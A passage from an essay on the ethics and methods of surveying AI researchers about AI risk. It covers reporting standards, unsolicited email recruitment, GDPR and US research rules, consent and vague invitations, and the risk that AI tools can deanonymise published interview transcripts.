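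Readers need the exact share to do any of this, and the "more than half" in the summary of Sandle's article is too vague. The break-even ratio is 1.04 if it means 51% and 1.9 if it means 65%.

### What a survey has to report

The ESPAI team's account of its 2023 invitations, published by AI Impacts, is a good model because it gives separate counts of the emails sent, the emails that failed and the people who responded. For readers to check a result in the ways described here, a survey report should include:

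- **The frame:** where the names came from, how many there were and which groups the list leaves out
- **The counts:** how many people the team invited, reached, heard from and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion
- **The recruitment:** the full invitation, the dates, the payments and the number of responses from each channel and after each reminder
- **The traits:** sector, country and seniority for respondents and, where possible, for everyone on the list
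- **The answers:** the exact wording of each question, the number of people who saw it and the full distribution of answers, including "don't know"
- **The data:** an anonymised file, with groups large enough that nobody can identify a respondent

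## Contacting researchers who did not ask to be contacted

Sending reminders, following up nonrespondents and combining lists all involve writing to people who have not agreed to be contacted. Before a researcher can accept or refuse a survey on AI risk, the survey team has already found, stored and used their address. The law usually allows this, but a careless team can annoy researchers and make them less likely to answer the next survey.

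### Emailing software developers

Teams that study programmers ran into these problems before most of the large surveys of AI researchers. Programmers share code on GitHub, which publishes a record of their activity, often with an email address. *On the Unhappiness of Software Developers* (2017) collected 456,283 contact entries from these records.

*Worse Than Spam* (Baltes and Diehl, 2017) compares several ways of recruiting software developers for surveys. For a 2013 survey with 394 participants, Baltes and Diehl approached their own contacts, online communities and companies. They also persuaded a German news site for developers to publish an article about the survey, which produced about 43% of the responses. For a later survey, they emailed a random sample of active Java programmers, using addresses from GHTorrent, a public collection of GitHub data. This was their only method that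 didn't produce a convenience sample, but one developer complained that he got a similar email every week. He had gone along with the first 30 or so, but after several hundred he considered them "worse than spam", since Google at least filtered spam out.

Baltes and Diehl point out that unsolicited invitations create a sampling problem as well as an ethical one. The most active developers get the most invitations and so become less likely to answer, which biases samples towards those invited less often. The same may be true of AI researchers who publish a lot. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, authors with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than others to respond, although they may have been busier.

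GHTorrent removed all email addresses from its data in March 2016, after some users raised legal and privacy objections. Later teams therefore lost a convenient sampling frame, even if no one had complained about them.

Formal complaints seem uncommon. *Challenges in Survey Research* (2019) describes a mailing to more than 30,000 developers that drew a tolerable number of complaints, though one very annoyed recipient asked GitHub to investigate the team. But many recipients may have minded without complaining, because deleting an email is easier.

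Some teams have been more selective. *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024) emailed only 3,255 active developers who had chosen to show their address publicly. About a fifth of its 1,724 participants came from these emails, so roughly one in ten recipients took part. A year after the last response, the team sent a follow-up survey only to the 341 participants who had given an email address.

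Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, hides its users' email addresses to protect them from spam. Researchers found addresses for 93,772 users anyway by matching them to GitHub accounts with the same email address. *Understanding How and Why Developers Seek and Analyze API-related Opinions* (2021) sampled 900 people from that list. It let recipients opt out, in line with Canadian anti-spam rules, and excluded 4,255 people who were also on the list for its pilot survey. These steps were considerate, but the recipients had used a site that kept their addresses private.

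### The Princeton privacy study

In December 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University were studying how websites handle requests under two privacy laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a Californian law. They used an automated system to find contact addresses and send questions.

According to Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton professor who led the study, the system sent an email describing the study when it rated an address as fairly likely to be correct. For an address it rated as more likely to be correct, it sent one or several emails that imitated questions from ordinary users, much as a "secret shopper" tests a store.

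According to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, the emails asked for an answer within 45 days, and their wording made some recipients fear legal action or an investigation. MediaPost also reports that the emails didn't mention Princeton or research. That is true of the emails that imitated real questions, but one message the researchers sent on 14 December mentioned both in its first sentence (Princeton University, 2021).

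Jeff Kosseff, a professor of cybersecurity law, criticised the Princeton study on Twitter, arguing that many small websites would have to pay lawyers to work out a reply without knowing that they were part of a study (quoted in Boing Boing, *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued*, 2021).

Mayer apologised and took responsibility. The team stopped sending emails on 15 December, told recipients to disregard the earlier ones and deleted all the responses by the end of the month, so the recipients' effort was wasted. In *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya thought the study might have made it harder for people to use their privacy rights, presumably because websites would be more suspicious of genuine requests.

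Princeton's ethics board had ruled beforehand that the study was not research on human subjects, because it was about websites' policies. The ruling was defensible, but it meant the board's usual protections didn't apply to the people who had to read and answer the emails. A survey of AI researchers' opinions collects information about people, so the board's reasoning wouldn't apply to it.

The Princeton study is only weak evidence against honest survey invitations. Most of the harm came from recipients believing that they had to reply and that the questions came from a member of the public. An invitation to a survey on AI risk can avoid this harm by saying in the first few lines who sent it, what the research is, and that the recipient is free to ignore it.

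### The rules in the United States

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on research with people, covers research that the federal government conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It may not cover research by a non-profit with only private funding.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a survey of adults is exempt from most of the Common Rule if it meets at least one of these conditions:

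- The team records the answers in a way that makes it hard to identify respondents.
- A leak of the answers would not reasonably expose respondents to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- Respondents are identifiable, but an ethics board has carried out a "limited review".

The University of North Texas' *Exempt Research Categories* explains that in a limited review, the board's chair or an experienced reviewer checks that the team will protect respondents' privacy and keep their data confidential. Under University of Michigan guidance, this review applies to sensitive answers that a team stores with names, email addresses, a code that leads back to a person, or details such as employment history that could identify someone.

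A private survey link is a code of this kind if the team can connect it to the answers. Most professors would suffer little harm if their estimate of extinction risk leaked, but an engineer who criticised their employer's safety practices could lose their job. A survey of lab staff would therefore probably have to meet the first or third condition.

None of the three conditions limits how a team can obtain addresses or how often it can write to them. An address printed on a paper isn't "private information" under the rule, because its owner can't expect it to stay private. A university's ethics board may still examine recruitment as part of a wider review. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey on AI consciousness that used addresses found through web scraping (automatic copying from websites) and manual searches. New York University's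 board approved the study.

CAN-SPAM, the US federal law on commercial email, covers messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service, according to a Federal Trade Commission guide. It doesn't cover a plain survey invitation from a university, even an unsolicited one. An invitation that also advertised a company's chatbot or a paid newsletter could be covered if a reasonable reader would take it for an advertisement.

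### The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The GDPR applies when a team in the EU records an identifiable person's name or email address, even if the details came from a public web page. It is less clear whether the law binds an American team that writes to an author in Berlin, because the GDPR covers organisations outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025.

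A team doesn't need someone's consent to send the first email, but it does need a legal basis for using their data. Public universities often rely on "public task", which requires a law that gives them the job of doing research. Non-profits and companies are more likely to rely on "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, finalised its advice on this basis in November 2026. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), an organisation must show before it starts that:

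- its interest is lawful and clearly stated
- no less intrusive method would work just as well
- the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its own

The second condition makes sampling bias part of the legal argument. If an open call could produce an equally good sample, a team would have little reason to collect thousands of addresses. But open calls attract self-selected respondents, so a team that wants to estimate percentages has a reasonable case for writing to a known list. That case is weaker if the team only wants a range of opinions.

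The third condition requires a team to consider what people would reasonably expect. An author who prints an address on a paper expects questions about the paper, but may not expect a survey on AI risk. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (April 2026), however, a team can often give scientific research significant weight in this balance. The EDPB also accepts that using contact details to find possible participants can count as part of the research.

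This applies only to genuine research. The draft lists six signs of it, including a systematic method, ethical standards, independence and openness to criticism. A campaign group that surveyed researchers and published only the answers that helped its cause would have trouble meeting them. The EU may also add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed one in November 2025 (Wyber, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, 2026), and the final wording had yet to be negotiated when Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* appeared a year later. In the UK, the 2025 changes cover any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including private and commercial work, according to guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator (*The research, archiving and statistics provisions*, 2026).

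#### Telling people where their address came from

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that gets someone's data from another source must tell them so. If it plans to use the data to contact them, it must tell them no later than the first message. The UK text, *Rights of the data subject*, requires the notice to cover who holds the data, why, on what legal basis and for how long, where the data came from, and how to object or complain. A survey team can put the main points in the email and link to the rest.

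*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) exempts organisations from having to inform people if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research. The UK has a similar exception, but the ICO warns organisations in *Are there any exceptions* not to use it routinely. A team that is already emailing someone would struggle to argue that informing them takes disproportionate effort, since it need only add a few lines to the email.

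The exception makes more sense for people a team lists but never contacts. About 65,700 authors on the UCL team's list never received an invitation and may not know the list existed. Telling them by email would create more unwanted email, so a notice on the project's website seems better. A notice would also be a sensible minimum when a team looks up nonrespondents' public details to check for bias, since those people never agreed to take part.

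Article 14 also requires the team to state its purpose, which limits how vague an invitation can be. "Research on AI researchers' views about the future of AI" would probably be enough. Another exception applies when giving the information would seriously impair the research, and a team could argue for it if it feared that a fuller description would skew who responded.

#### The right to object, and safeguards for research

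Article 21 gives people a right to object to the use of their data, whether the research team relies on public task or legitimate interests as its legal basis. Under the EDPB's draft, the team may reject an objection if its work is necessary for a task in the public interest under EU or national law. That exception might justify keeping data the team has already analysed, but sending another reminder to someone who has asked not to get any seems unlikely to be necessary for the research.

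Article 89 requires teams that use the research exceptions to protect people's data. In practice, a survey team should collect only the details it needs, store addresses separately from answers and delete them when it no longer needs them. National laws can also restrict some rights, including the right to object, where using them would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A team that surveys researchers in several countries may therefore face slightly different rules in each.

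### Professional codes and website terms

Some professional codes are stricter than the law. Baltes and Diehl quote one from the Council of American Survey Research Organizations (CASRO), a trade body that has since merged into the Insights Association. The code banned recruiting respondents by unsolicited email and required researchers to have a substantive existing relationship with anyone they emailed. It also banned collecting email addresses from public web pages.

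*Challenges in Survey Research* quotes a similar Insights Association rule against collecting addresses from websites without telling people they are being recruited. The paper concludes that taking contact details from GitHub or Stack Overflow would be unethical, although its authors had themselves emailed more than 30,000 developers.

Other codes are more permissive. AAPOR members promise to tell respondents who ask how their contact details were obtained, which assumes that some respondents will not have supplied them. The international code of ESOMAR, a market research association, requires researchers to identify themselves promptly and to state the general purpose of their research as soon as the method allows. The imitation questions in the Princeton study would have failed the identification requirement, whereas ESPAI's vague but signed invitation seems to meet both.

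Taken literally, the CASRO rule would have prohibited ESPAI, the UCL survey and nearly every other survey of AI researchers that used a known list of authors. Baltes and Diehl want researchers in their field to discuss the problem and write their own guidelines. They don't recommend that the field adopt the CASRO rule.

GitHub forbids people to use information from the site to send unsolicited emails, and LinkedIn forbids scraping. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for private organisations that train AI models, suggests leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping as one safeguard. Survey teams could reasonably do the same, especially as conference papers provide most of the addresses they need.

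### Is it fair to write to people who did not ask?

The simplest argument for unsolicited invitations is that authors publish their email addresses so that strangers can write to them. Critics reply that people share information for a particular purpose. One GitHub user quoted by Baltes and Diehl had shown an address so that people could write privately about problems in the community, not to invite research surveys.

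The objection that publishing is not an invitation to be surveyed has some force, but it is weaker for scientists than for hobby programmers. A question about AI's future is at least related to an AI author's published work, and researchers normally answer other researchers' questions as part of their job. The case for treating publication as an invitation is strongest for corresponding authors, who have agreed to receive letters about a paper, and weaker for a student listed as seventh author, whose address the survey team had to find elsewhere.

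Another argument is that the burden on each person is tiny. If each email takes ten seconds to read and delete, the roughly 15,700 people who received up to six messages about the 2023 ESPAI and didn't respond would have spent about 260 hours on them in total, or less than six minutes for each response received. For the UCL survey, which sent each person up to three messages, the figure would be about nine minutes per completed questionnaire. That is a modest amount of time for a result that governments and journalists use, although the people who spend it get nothing in return.

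Each team counts only the emails it sends, but a researcher may be on several teams' lists. Someone on the lists for ESPAI, UCL and the AI consciousness survey who never responded could have received at least ten emails in about nine months. Survey teams could send fewer emails to the same people by dividing authors among themselves, as ESPAI did with another team in 2022, or by sharing a list of people who don't want invitations. A shared list would have to be secure, and recipients would have to agree to it.

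Critics also fear that surveys use up researchers' goodwill. If a badly run survey makes researchers stop opening such emails, it mostly harms later teams, so each team has too little reason to be careful. Declining goodwill could explain why ESPAI's response rate has fallen with every round, but so could changes in venues, timing and spam filters.

The best argument for contacting researchers unasked is that the alternatives give worse samples. If survey teams could contact only people who had volunteered, their samples would consist mostly of enthusiasts and activists. This argument seems to me decisive for a large survey of published authors, but only if the survey is done well. A student project that emails 20,000 people and gets a 2% response rate imposes most of the same burden without producing reliable estimates.

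### Home addresses, lab accounts, direct messages and reminders

A letter to someone's home tells them that a stranger has looked up where they live. If the survey team could reach them at work, it would be hard to show under the GDPR that it needed the home address. Personal email addresses are less clear-cut. Students often print one on their papers because their university account will expire, and a team can treat it like any other published address. A personal address found in a leaked database or bought from a data broker is different, because its owner never chose to publish it.

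AI labs can often read messages on their employees' work accounts, so an invitation to criticise the company's safety record could be awkward for an employee even if they delete it. The first message should therefore be neutral, and its link should work on a personal device so that the employee can answer outside the company's network. Survey teams should also avoid guessing addresses from a company's usual format, because a guess may reach the wrong person and uses an address that nobody at the company has published. Contacting lab staff has unusually large benefits because other methods miss so many of them, but the possible harm to each person is also unusually large.

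A direct message on LinkedIn or X shows the recipient who is writing and lets them block the sender. But many people rarely check messages from strangers, so a team can't tell whether silence means refusal. Sending the same text to hundreds of people may also break the platform's rules. Recipients may find it harder to refuse a message from a colleague or a well-known figure in the field than an email from a survey team. Direct messages are probably best for following up with a few people whose email addresses have failed.

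In 2022, reminders roughly doubled ESPAI's response rate, so allowing only one email per person would cut the sample by about half. But each reminder goes to people who have ignored the earlier messages, and later ones are more likely to reach people who have decided not to take part. There is no agreed limit. Two or three reminders over several weeks seem easier to defend than AI Impacts' four in little more than a week, and would give people who were travelling time to reply.

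Letting people opt out matters more than the exact number of messages they receive. CAN-SPAM gives companies ten business days to honor an opt-out, which is longer than ESPAI's 2023 survey stayed open after the main invitation, so a survey team should remove people before it sends the next reminder. It also has to keep a minimal record of who opted out, or it may add them again when it next builds a list.

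Respecting opt-outs reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose that 15% of the people invited respond and 5% of the rest opt out. If the team later got answers from everyone else, it would be missing only about 4% of those invited, so any percentage it estimated could be off by at most about four points.

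## Consent to take part, to be quoted and to be referred

If a survey invitation is vague, people are less able to accept or refuse because of their views on AI risk, but those who accept know little about what they have agreed to. Ethicists call it **incomplete disclosure** when researchers withhold part of a study's topic or purpose until people have agreed to take part. For most conference authors, a survey team can solve this problem by explaining what was left out in a few sentences before the first question. This is harder to solve for frontier-lab staff, because the topic itself could get them into trouble.

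### The argument for a vague invitation

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace lists obscuring the topic among the measures that protect ESPAI from bias. The full case for doing so has four premises:

1. If an invitation mentions AI risk, people's opinions about AI risk will affect whether they respond.
2. If it mentions only the future of AI, their opinions will matter less.
3. Answering questions about AI is unlikely to harm respondents.
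4. Respondents learn what the survey covers before they have committed themselves, and can leave.

The birdwatching experiment supports the first premise. A team could test the second by sending a random half of its list an invitation that mentions extinction and comparing the two halves' answers.

*The Belmont Report*, the US health department's 1979 statement of research ethics, allows incomplete disclosure under three conditions. It must be truly necessary for the research, it must not hide any risk to participants that is more than minimal, and the team must have a plan for debriefing participants where appropriate and sharing the results with them. The report also requires researchers to answer direct questions truthfully and forbids them from withholding information about risks to get people to cooperate.

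"Risk" here means risk to the participant, so an invitation that leaves out extinction doesn't hide a risk from the researchers it invites. It is harder to show that leaving it out is necessary, because mentioning extinction would make a survey more biased but not worthless, and saving the team trouble doesn't count as a reason. The case for leaving it out is reasonable for ESPAI's 5% median, which a modest imbalance in who responds could change, but weak for a study that only collects arguments.

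The American rules on consent add a stricter test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), people must receive the information "that a reasonable person would want to have" before deciding. If the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable, an ethics board can let a team omit some standard details, including the purpose of the research, but the reasonable-person test still applies. Under the same conditions, the board can instead waive consent altogether, which also removes the test. Many surveys are exempt from these rules, but the test is still a good standard for them.

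This test conflicts with the first premise. If knowing the topic changes people's decisions, some of them would want to know it before they decide. The more effective a vague invitation is, the more people it recruits who would have refused had they known the topic. Their reasons for refusing may be reasonable. Thomas Dietterich objected to ESPAI's questions, and others declined because they feared how people would use the results.

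The best solution is to treat the email and the consent as separate steps. The team uses the email only to ask people to open a link. On the linked page, before the first question, it can explain that the survey covers human extinction, who is paying for it and what the team will publish. Anyone who declines at that point has lost only a minute or two to a vague email. In the 2023 ESPAI, by contrast, extinction first came up on the third page of questions.

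A full description would again lead some people to refuse because of their opinions, but the team could at least count them. Suppose 3,300 people open a survey, 300 leave at the description, and 40% of the 3,000 who stay are worried about AI risk. The share of worried people among all 3,300 must then be between 36% and 45%, depending on how many of the 300 are worried. The team can't calculate such a narrow range if it also has to include people who delete the email.

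People must also be free to leave a survey after they start it. If a $50 payment depends on finishing, someone who objects to a question after ten minutes has to give up the money to leave. A team could avoid this by paying everyone who starts, at least when it has invited known people through private links.

### Gates's interviews with conference authors

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and their reactions to arguments about its risks. Most had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The invitation, which Gates later posted online, described a study of how active AI researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field". The invitation did not mention AI safety, though one of its two sample questions was about AI's largest benefits and risks.

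The invitation therefore revealed more about the topic than ESPAI's did, but not that the interviewer would also argue for a position. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post about 11 of the interviews, Gates (2022) describes laying out reasons to worry about long-term risks, recommends the transcripts to people doing "outreach", and discusses how to change researchers' minds. In a follow-up five to six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

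Someone who agrees to give their opinion might want to know that the interviewer hopes to influence it. The interviewer could say so at the start of the call without affecting who accepted the invitation.

Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded. Gates thinks the sample leaned towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. A vague invitation is meant to avoid selecting people by their views on AI risk, and these traits have no obvious connection to those views. But friendly people may be more inclined to agree with an interviewer, which could make the field look easier to persuade than it is.

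The 11 researchers in the first post had agreed that Gates could share their anonymised transcripts. An ethics board oversaw the study that included the other 86 interviews, and Gates wrote that those transcripts would not be public. But according to the announcement of the *“AI Risk Discussions” website*, the project later published 83 transcripts after the researchers gave permission and helpers removed identifying details. Two researchers, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, also agreed to be named.

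Asking people again is the right way to change such a plan. It also has an advantage over asking only before the interview, when people are giving permission to publish things they haven't said yet.

### When anonymised interviews can be traced

Agreeing to have a transcript published anonymously protects interviewees less if readers can work out who they are. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, including 125 with scientists. An AI system had conducted the interviews, and Anthropic had redacted some details.

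Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that AI models with web search could trace some of the scientists. Of 24 transcripts that mentioned a publication, Li matched six to specific works. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Other teams had similar results with the same data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six matches, possibly of the same people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an AI agent searched for 33 scientists and claimed to have identified 11, though two of those matches contradicted the transcripts. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews, and a first pass pointed to a named individual in 61 of them, about 5%.

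The exact counts are uncertain because the researchers had no list of participants to check against. But Li compared the six matches by hand and found they agreed on details such as methods, timelines and team make-up. Some of the works were dissertations, which have only one author.

Li asked Anthropic to take the data down, at least temporarily, and to seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

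Anthropic kept that promise literally, since it attributed nothing to anyone, but it published enough for others to attribute statements to participants. Its advice to participants was also hard to follow, because the AI interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final output, and few could do that without giving identifying details.

The same danger applies to interviews about AI risk, which often begin with the participant's own research. Gates's participants gave their permission before this kind of search was easy. A team asking for permission today should warn people that software may be able to identify them, and that this may become easier as they publish more papers. Publishing short quotations is safer than publishing whole transcripts.

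### Risks particular to lab staff

A colleague may recognise a lab employee from a few details in a report, without using any software. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. If one in ten works on safety testing, one in ten joined in the past year and one in ten studied in Germany, and these traits are unrelated, only about one person will have all three. A report that mentions all three effectively identifies that person, even if each detail seems harmless by itself.

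Employment contracts are another danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

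A written comment about an unreleased model might reveal a trade secret, though a multiple-choice answer about the probability of extinction is unlikely to. A contract that forbids criticism could also cover remarks that contain no secrets. Survey teams should therefore ask lab staff to leave out confidential information, and should make every written question optional. They can't release anyone from a contract, and their consent forms shouldn't imply that they can.

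Whistleblower law offers survey respondents limited protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. According to the text on FindLaw, the report must go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a similarly protected colleague who can investigate, which leaves out academics and journalists.

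The protection is also narrow in other ways. It applies to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", a phrase whose limits are unclear. The danger they report must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even when danger is imminent.

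The whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law leave out contractors, although companies often hire them to test models for safety. Early drafts covered contractors and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists their removal among the amendments. As of August 2026, federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal.

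Suppose an engineer has good reason to believe that her company is breaking its own published safety framework. SB 53 protects her if she tells the attorney general, but not if she tells an interviewer. Interviewers should know this before they ask whether a company follows its framework, and should be able to direct her to the attorney general's hotline.

The third premise of the argument for vague invitations is therefore doubtful for lab staff. A question about their employer's safety record exposes them to risk, so the team must tell them about it before they agree to take part. But a detailed email to a work account could also cause them trouble, so the full description belongs on a page linked from a neutral email.

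### Safeguards in the 2025 lab interviews

Field and colleagues used a careful consent procedure in their interview study of automated AI research. They prepared an information sheet for participants and, before the first question, read them a script explaining the topic, the recording and the right to skip questions. Participants then consented aloud by saying "I confirm".

Participants were anonymous by default but could ask to be named. The team promised to delete the recordings, generalise any detail that could identify participants or anyone else, and delete the transcripts when the research was over. Participants could withdraw or change their answers within 48 hours, and could review their quotations before publication.

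Spoken consent suits lab staff because it leaves no signed form, although a recording of someone's voice identifies them just as well until the team deletes it. Letting participants review their quotations is probably the most useful protection, since they know better than the interviewer which phrases their colleagues would recognise.

The deadline for withdrawing seems too early. Under the script, participants can withdraw only until the team anonymises the transcript. But the team must have kept some record of who said what to show people their own quotations later, so it could probably have accepted later withdrawals too.

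The script also leaves out who else would handle what participants said. The team transcribed the interviews with either a private copy of OpenAI's Whisper or an outside service, Otter.AI, and used Anthropic's Claude to sort the anonymised transcripts. Some participants worked at Anthropic and others at its competitors. Anthropic staff probably didn't read the transcripts, but a lab employee might reasonably want to know how they would be handled before speaking.

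The main text of the published paper identifies participants only by general descriptions such as "PhD student", but an appendix names one student's university. The student may have approved this. If not, the paper gives more detail than the script allowed, which was only an occupation and a type of institution. Before publishing, a team should collect in one place all the details the paper includes about each participant, because readers can also combine them.

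### Giving a colleague's name

At the end of each interview, Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend other researchers. This is normal in snowball sampling, but the people named haven't agreed to anything and may never find out that they were named.

A recommended person's name and job title are usually public, but the reason for recommending them may not be. If a participant suggests someone who "might disagree", the team learns something about that person's opinions. A note such as "privately very worried about the next model" could damage the person's career if it leaked, and they would have had no chance to correct it.

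When the team contacts a colleague whom a participant suggested, the GDPR requires it to tell her where it got her details, but it has promised the participant anonymity. Saying only that "a colleague" suggested her might satisfy the law. If she works in a group of five, though, she would know that the participant was one of four people.

The simplest way to avoid sharing a colleague's name without her consent is to let participants pass on the invitation themselves, as they do in respondent-driven sampling. A participant could also ask the colleague first and give the team her name only if she agrees.

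Both approaches make it harder to measure nonresponse, because the team doesn't know who received the invitation and can't send reminders. It can recover part of this information by asking participants how many people they invited. It should also ask managers not to invite their own staff, who may find it hard to say no. According to HHS, pressure from people in authority can make consent invalid.

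Interviewers can also collect information about participants' coworkers without asking for names. Field and colleagues asked participants whether their coworkers talked about automated research and whether they were worried. Quoting "Most of my team is worried" is fairly safe, but "My manager is worried" can expose the manager if readers can identify the speaker. A study team should therefore protect the people mentioned in an interview as carefully as the person speaking.

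### Coding public posts

A research team can also avoid recruitment by collecting what AI researchers have written publicly and sorting it by opinion. American research rules generally don't require consent for this, because people can't expect their public posts to stay private. The GDPR still applies if the posts identify people.

Whether it is fair to count or quote a public statement depends on what its author was trying to do. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted others to count and quote them. Someone who writes "we're all doomed" under a video of a clumsy robot may be joking, in which case a team that codes the remark as a prediction of extinction attributes to them an opinion they did not express. Before publishing a list of named researchers and their views, a team should send each researcher its interpretation and correct any mistakes.

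Pseudonymous posts need more protection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* also describes building profiles of people from their posts on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Removing a username does little if a reader can find the post by searching for the quotation. Teams can reduce the danger by paraphrasing posts and publishing only group totals. This wouldn't make the totals representative, however, because researchers who post about AI risk may have stronger views than those who don't.

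### Consent as a second filter

People who agree to take part may still refuse to be quoted, named or included in a published dataset. If people with certain opinions refuse more often than others, the published material will be biased even if the original sample was representative.

Suppose a team interviews 100 lab employees, half of them worried about their company's models. Only 40% of the worried employees allow the team to quote them, compared with 80% of the others. The team can then quote 20 worried people and 40 others, so a reader of the quotations would think that a third of the staff were worried. Bias in who agrees to be quoted can also offset bias in who agrees to take part. If worried employees were 1.5 times as likely as others to take part, but half as likely to allow quotation once they had, they would be 0.75 times as likely as others to do both.

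Real surveys also lose people at the consent stage. The published results of the 2026 safety summit poll cover only the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. In the 2021 poll by a MIRI employee, only 27 of 44 respondents gave an affiliation. The UCL team apparently lost a fifth of its completed questionnaires at the consent form, though some people may have missed the button. If 20% of those excluded thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, the overall share with that view would have been 11% instead of 9%.

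It is right to exclude people who haven't consented, but a survey team can lose fewer answers by asking for each permission separately. Someone may agree to be counted in a total but not quoted, or to be quoted but not named. The team should also state on the consent form whether it will release an anonymised data file, since other researchers may use the file for purposes nobody has thought of yet.

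In Gates's project, the statistical analysis covered all 97 interviews, but only 83 transcripts are public. If 33 of the public transcripts, or 40%, contained a certain opinion, the share among all 97 participants could be from 34% to 48%. Someone who read only the two interviews published under real names would know even less about the group. If a team reports how many people it interviewed, counted, quoted and named, readers can work out how much each refusal could have changed the result.
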